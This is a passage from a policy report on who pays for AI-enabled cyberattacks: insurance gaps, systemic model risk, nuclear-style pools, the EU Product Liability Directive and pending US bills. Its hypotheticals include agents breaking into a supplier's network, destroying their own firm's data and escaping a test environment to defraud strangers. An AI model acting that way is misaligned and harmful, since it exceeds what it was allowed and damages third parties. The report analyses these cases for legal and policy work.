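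| Incident | Cover that would probably apply | Wording that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a model to rob a hospital | The hospital's cyber policy, as for any break-in | A low limit for AI claims, or an exclusion for widespread events |
| A fraudster hijacks a phone company's agent | The phone company's cyber policy | A requirement of unauthorised access, since the agent's access was valid |
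| A logistics company's agent breaks into a supplier | The supplier's cyber policy for its own costs, and the logistics company's liability cover for the supplier's claim | A definition of "user" that means only people, or an exclusion for agents |
| A firm's own agent destroys its data | Possibly none | A requirement of an attack or security failure |

Specialist insurers fill some of these gaps. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover that pays when a model performs worse than an agreed target. Armilla covers AI errors up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI wording to seven kinds of policy. AXA XL's AI extension covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, so it excludes most small businesses.

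### What underwriters ask about agents

Firms that run AI agents face new questions when they renew their cyber insurance. In April, the risk-modelling company CyberCube advised insurers to look at how a firm governs its agents, what permissions the agents have, which other systems they connect to and what they log (Insurance Times, 2026). A court would consider largely the same points when deciding whether an operator had been careless. The insurer Beazley already asks structured questions about AI governance before offering cover.

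Good answers to an insurer's questions are hard to verify. Li, an actuary, points in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* to thin records of what an agent did and to behaviour that varies between runs. An agent's record may mean little after its developer updates the model, whereas a driver's record predicts later accidents reasonably well. AIUC tries to keep up with such changes by making cover conditional on a certificate with quarterly outside tests. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing each combination of customer, task and recorded steps separately. An agent that only reads invoices would then cost less to insure than one that pays them, but the insurer would need detailed logs that many operators lack.

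An insurer can also use the answers against the firm. Zorz (2026), in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, interviews David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps policyholders recover from insurers, about how statements on AI governance can become binding promises that an insurer uses to deny a claim. Suppose a firm declares in January that an employee approves every payment its agent makes, and in June lets the agent make small payments alone. After a fraud in August, it could be in the same position as ICS.

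### One model, many claims

Insurance works because most policyholders do not suffer losses in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the firms' risks are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims is under 0.2%, so $20 million is nearly always enough. Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms run agents on the same model, and the 1% is the yearly chance that a flaw in it lets attackers into every firm at once. The expected payout is still $10 million a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that the insurer owes $1 billion.

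One problem in widely used software could already cause losses at many insured companies at once, as the MOVEit thefts and the CrowdStrike outage show. AI adds to this risk because a few models are now built into many otherwise unrelated products. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that the industry can absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake. Allen draws too sharp a contrast between this risk and ordinary cyber risk, in which, Allen argues, a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software.

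Insurers usually exclude such events, and disputes follow over what the exclusion covers. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government attributed to Russia, the drug company Merck spent years fighting insurers that invoked a war exclusion to avoid covering about $1.4 billion of losses. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the remaining parties settled in January 2024. Lloyd's of London has since required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. An exclusion for "systemic" AI failures would raise similar disputes, and a breached firm might learn only after an attack that it cannot claim because too many other firms were hit.

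### Cover for developers

The largest developers cannot buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one copyright case. Some technology companies use a *captive*, an insurer they own. A captive sets money aside, but the risk stays within the corporate group unless the captive buys reinsurance.

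A rich developer can compensate the victims of an ordinary data theft without insurance. Insurance matters when a disaster would bankrupt the developer, as in Ramakrishnan's $200 billion example, or when a small operator has few assets. Legal scholars and AI researchers have therefore proposed making insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring it for some uses of AI and combining it with strict liability for some harms. For catastrophes too large to insure, the paper proposes expanding punitive damages, including in cases that came close to a much worse outcome.

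Compulsory cover does not create liability, however. If courts decide that developers owe nothing to third parties robbed by a customer, the developers' insurers owe those third parties nothing either. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) therefore pairs mandatory insurance with clear assignment of liability, modeled on nuclear power. FDD argues, about cyber insurance generally, that forcing firms to buy a scarce product without increasing the supply only raises its price.

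The nuclear model is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of each power station must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised to consider further measures but has not committed money. The insurance covers whichever company was at fault, and after the most serious accidents defendants give up many of their usual defences. The worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, so reactor operators have never had to make the additional contributions.

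GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC-led report on silent cover, raises the idea of a similar mutual fund for AI developers. In Allen's account of the idea, each developer would carry about $500 million of private cover, with an industry pool in the low tens of billions above it. One difficulty is the small number of members. Five developers sharing a $20 billion pool equally would owe $4 billion each, many times what a nuclear operator owes per reactor, and a careful developer would pay for a reckless rival's disaster. But that prospect could also give each member a strong reason to inspect the others. Nuclear operators founded a body to do that after Three Mile Island.

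### The CSIS proposals

Allen's paper, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes four proposals.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A national database of AI incidents, anonymous and voluntary for most, compulsory for severe ones | Insurers lack data on losses |
| A federal and state working group on exclusions, with a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI | Firms do not know what they have bought |
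| A federal backstop above private and industry layers, prepared now and used only for certified catastrophes | No insurer can absorb thousands of claims at once |
| Licensed independent bodies that check AI systems against set standards | Insurers cannot see how customers use AI |

The database has the widest support. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers improve security, also want regulators to require standardised incident data. Allen would model the database on the aviation system, in which pilots report near misses in return for limited protection from penalties. Allen thinks AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, because a report that a model invented a medical code, for example, does not help an attacker. That is less true of intrusions, because a report might describe a method that still works. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests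 also estimating losses from events that have not happened yet. The government's terrorism insurance programme makes insurers do this for imagined attacks every year, and could do the same for AI.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will grow as cyber insurance did. Allen replies that better data would bring that market sooner, and that a government backstop for the worst losses would cost nothing if nobody needed it. The second claim is doubtful, because a backstop lowers what insurers and developers must set aside for those losses, which can weaken their caution even in years without a claim. The AIUC report warns of this effect in the terrorism programme, which is why Allen prefers the nuclear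 layers.

Weil objects to the fourth proposal, comparing developers that choose and pay their own checkers to the banks that shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that the state would license the checkers, that they could not own shares in their clients, and that an insurer relying on their reports would still have its own money at risk. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for the paper. The insurer's stake is the best of the three safeguards, but it works only if the insurer can refuse a bad certificate. If a legislature also protected certified companies from lawsuits, insurers would face fewer claims and have less reason to be careful.

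Neither the backstop nor the pool would help with most break-ins. A hospital's $10 million loss is far below any threshold that Allen discusses, so it would fall on ordinary policies. Requiring operators of powerful agents to carry modest liability insurance might help the hospital more. If the security-testing firm whose stolen login was used in the attack had $5 million of cover, the hospital could recover half its loss, provided that the firm had been careless and had answered its insurer's questions truthfully.

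## Statutes and bills that would set the split

If a hospital cannot show that a developer owed it a duty of care, or if the economic loss rule bars its claim, it needs a legislature to change the law before it can recover from the developer. By December 2026 the EU had finished its main law on the subject, while the US Congress had several drafts but had not passed a statute. The American proposals differ most on whether a developer should pay only when its model does something nobody asked for, or also when the model does what a criminal asked.

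### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds software to the definition of a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so a hosted AI model counts. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It replaces a 1985 directive under which the maker of a defective product must compensate the people the product injures, no matter how careful the maker was. The new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

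A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements, so a security flaw can be a defect. The maker remains responsible for whatever it still controls after the sale. If it could have issued a security update and did not, it cannot defend itself by showing that the product was safe when it shipped.

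The directive treats the attacker's crime more simply than most American states do. Under Article 13, a maker's liability does not shrink because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the exploitation of a security weakness as an example. A court therefore assigns no share of the loss to the attacker. Nor does it assign one to a hospital whose poor security let the attacker in, at least when an injured patient sues the software's maker, though the maker can seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. Only the patient's own fault, such as ignoring an update on a device at home, can reduce the award.

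The directive is much narrower about who can claim and for what. Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a hospital's AI scheduling software, copies the patient records and shuts down the wards.

| Loss | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers an injury because treatment stops | Yes, against the software's maker |
| A patient's records appear online | No, unless the leak causes a medically recognised psychological illness |
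| A patient's own health diary, stored in the software, is destroyed | Yes, for the cost of restoring it |
| The hospital pays investigators and loses income | No |
| The hospital has to replace damaged servers | No, because it used them only for professional purposes |

Only individuals can claim, and the preamble rules out liability for purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. The usual justification for excluding companies is that they can insure themselves and negotiate contracts. The preamble also cites the risk of excessive litigation over business data, and excludes any data that someone uses even partly for work. But a breached company can sometimes take over another person's claim. If the hospital compensates the injured patient, national law may transfer the patient's rights to the hospital, which could then pursue the software's maker.

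The developer of the model that the thief used is a less likely defendant. The patient would have to prove that the model was defective, and a model that writes working code on request arguably is not. The directive therefore puts pressure mainly on companies like Progress Software, whose product let the attacker in.

### What remains for breached companies in Europe

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022 as a companion law, would have covered negligence claims by any kind of victim, including companies. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's negligence caused what the system did. Claimants would still have had to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care under national law and that the system's output caused their loss. In February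 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

National law therefore decides what a breached company can recover. France's civil code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, even if the damage is purely financial. Germany's main negligence provision protects life, health, property and similar rights, so a Munich hospital that lost only money would usually have to show that the defendant broke a statute meant to protect it or harmed it deliberately. EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so a careless operator could owe a French hospital millions and a German one nothing for the same mistake.

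The new directive does not apply in Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began a review of product liability in 2025.

### The US administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration would mostly rely on existing liability laws to divide losses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that those laws would be more effective than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

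Relying on existing law needs no vote in Congress, and judges can adapt it to new facts. But it assumes that existing law has an answer. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility for what they instruct models to do. Until a court settles that, the loss stays with the breached firm, which in practice favours developers.

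The administration has pressed harder for information. On 9 October 2026, after the disclosure of a breach involving Anthropic, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for delay. A breached firm cannot sue on the basis of that statement, but it could still benefit considerably from prompt disclosure, because it might learn which model was involved before the developer's logs disappear. In November the task force proposed leniency for companies that report voluntarily.

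### Rogue models and criminal customers in Congress

On 30 September several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. But a developer held liable for misuse would be paying for a customer's crime, which is different from paying for damage caused by its own model's behaviour.

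Most of the later drafts are closer to the first idea. In October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu, 2026). The bill focuses on harm that developers' agents cause.

The SAFE AI Act would divide liability more clearly. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would probably have had a claim against OpenAI without having to prove what OpenAI's staff knew. The rule would not give a hospital a claim against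 the developer if a thief used a chatbot to steal from it, because the thief intended the theft.

Hijacking fits neither case cleanly. When a fraudster takes over a phone company's customer-service agent, the fraudster intends the theft and the phone company does not. The statute would have to specify whose intention counts. If the operator's intention counts, the developer would pay for the phone company's decision to give one agent control of 300,000 accounts.

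In the case of the logistics company whose agent broke into a supplier's website, the developer would have to compensate the supplier but could then demand the money back from the logistics company under the developer's standard terms. A rule meant to make developers pay would therefore leave their customers paying unless it also overrode those contracts.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would apply product liability to AI systems by defining them as products. US courts are only beginning to rule on whether they are. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, which Ramakrishnan lists among the first major cases of its kind. The bill would allow suits over unsafe designs and missing warnings. Deployers would be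 liable mainly for systems they had substantially changed or deliberately misused. The bill appears to let only individuals and attorneys general sue, which would exclude breached companies, as in Europe.

Two other bills cover the period before a model causes harm. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan bill on transparency, outside audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post, that version would have overridden the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois but not general law, so negligence claims should have survived. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws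 in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Neither bill seems to give a breached firm a claim. Their audits and reports could supply evidence for a negligence suit, but a developer with a federal licence for its model would probably argue that the licence blocks state-law claims, as full approval does for medical devices. MONITOR's sponsors could prevent that argument by adding a sentence that preserves such claims.

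In September, Senate negotiators also discussed a "duty of care." *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes it as a power for the commerce secretary to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Unlike the duty in *Dittman*, developers would owe this one to the government. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December, the main bills took the opposite approach to state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

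None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but President Trump could still veto them.

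### State bills that expand or limit liability

S 358, a 2025 Rhode Island bill that did not pass, would have made developers liable without proof of carelessness when a model injured a non-user through an act that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. The developer would not have been liable if the user had intended the act. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty for agents is similar but would still require proof of carelessness.

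The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a broader text for states to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability on developers of the largest models, including for misuse. The liability would apply only if the harm reached one of four thresholds, within one event or over 12 months: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developers involved would be jointly liable and would then share the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

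Operators would owe nothing under this text, though victims could still sue them for negligence. The text would also cancel contracts that make a customer indemnify the developer. The SAFE AI Act leaves that gap open, which could defeat its rule. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would treat the most powerful models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

Illinois's SB 3444 would do nearly the opposite for disasters of similar size. A developer whose model helped cause 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, could escape liability if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, according to a WIRED report relayed in the blog post *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*. The bill does not appear to have become law. Illinois did enact a different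 measure on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's measures as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would pay whom | What triggers payment | Does it cover a thief's misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' September proposal | A call for legislation | Makers and users of advanced models; recipients not specified | Misuse | Yes |
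| CLAIM Act | Draft | Developers pay third parties | Harm by an agent | Uncertain |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Developers pay third parties | An act nobody intended | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced | Developers, and some deployers, pay individuals | Unsafe design or missing warning | Only if weak safeguards count as a design flaw |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Not enacted | No private claim described | None | No |
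| Rhode Island S 358 | Not enacted | Developers pay non-users | An act that would be wrongful if a person did it | No, if the user intended it |
| Future of Life Institute text | Offered to states | Developers pay victims | A catastrophe | Yes, above the thresholds |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Apparently not enacted | Nobody, if the developer qualifies | None | It would block claims above the thresholds |

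The published descriptions of the American proposals rarely mention the breached firm's own carelessness. If the final text of a proposal also left it out, courts would probably apply the state's usual comparative fault rules.

A theft of hospital records that caused a $10 million loss would fall far below the $1 billion threshold, so the hospital's position would be the same under SB 3444 and the Future of Life Institute's text. If the thief encrypted the hospital's systems and closed its emergency department for a week, the hospital might be able to invoke the institute's critical infrastructure threshold. The hospital would then have a reason to emphasise the disruption to care, and the developer would have a reason to minimise it.

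### The same theft under two proposals

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, proposed protecting developers who choose to submit to oversight by approved private bodies from tort claims over what their users do, including ordinary misuse. *Liability for misuse of models*, a LessWrong post on the proposal, explains that this protection would not apply if a developer lost control of its model. Ball thought OpenAI should be liable, for example, if one of its models escaped from a test environment and started defrauding strangers.

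Suppose a thief uses a hosted model to rob a hospital through a server it had failed to update. The hospital loses $10 million, including what it pays its patients, and the thief disappears. A jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to the thief, 35% to the hospital, and 15% to the developer, which had ignored a flagged account. The table compares Ball's shield with a statute like the one the senators called for in September. The senators have not published a rule for percentages, so the table assumes the developer would have to cover the thief's share as well as its own.

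| Rule | Developer pays | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability, if a court recognises a duty | $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Ball's shield | Nothing | $10 million |
| Liability for customers' misuse | $6.5 million | $3.5 million |

The hospital's own fault costs it $3.5 million under any of these rules, so the statutes affect only who pays the other $6.5 million. Under Ball's shield, the developer would owe nothing in court for failing to check the account, and the private overseer would have to punish it instead. Under the third rule, the developer pays more than four times its own share, which gives it a strong reason to review flagged accounts but also a reason to refuse honest security testers whose requests look suspicious.

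The two camps would mostly agree about attacks that nobody asked for. If a customer asked an agent to update a list of hospital suppliers and the agent broke into the hospital's network to do it, Ball's protection for misuse would not obviously apply, and the SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable. Congress could therefore pass a rule on unintended actions without first settling who pays when criminals misuse a model.

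### Shields, wider liability or regulation first

The main argument for shields is that a developer cannot control what millions of customers do, and that open-ended lawsuits would lead it to withhold useful abilities. Lawmakers can also offer a shield in exchange for information. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect developers that disclose details of their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The protection covered AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, so it would not have affected claims over a thief's attack. Offering protection in return for disclosure is still attractive, given Ramakrishnan's worry that fear of lawsuits stops developers from looking for dangers.

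The value of a liability shield depends on what the developer has to do in return. Publishing a report takes little effort, and a developer can publish an accurate report about weak safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI also objects that if shields or federal preemption remove liability, insurance prices no longer track the risk, and companies have little reason to buy cover for harm to others. Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, answers that contracts can deal with some harms to third parties, but concedes that they do not address catastrophes. Contracts also do little for a hospital robbed by a hacker with whom it has no agreement.

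The Future of Life Institute argues for wider liability on the grounds that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant design, training and safety decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories. The Institute for Law & AI adds that strict liability would make developers consider how to make their systems safe, whereas a law that only enforces safety plans encourages them to consider what the state could prove against them. It also argues that a developer whose models do more good than harm can afford to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer collects only part of the benefit. His reply is stronger for ordinary misuse, where the same abilities help honest customers every day, than for escaped agents, whose break-ins benefit almost nobody.

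A third group would regulate developers before anything goes wrong. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best of the liability rules but calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because of its effect on testing and disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that even California's new safety statute caps its financial penalties at $1 million, a trivial sum for the largest developers. Prior regulation would work best against rare disasters, because a bankrupt company could not pay for the damage. It would not compensate a hospital, which would still need a claim against someone when the safeguards failed.

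The practical objection to all the bills is the time they would take. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main federal bills but note that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that Washington is gridlocked and that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general" under existing consumer protection and product liability law. His firm has an interest in saying so, but courts seldom apply new liability rules to earlier events, so a hospital robbed in December 2026 will almost certainly have to rely on existing law.
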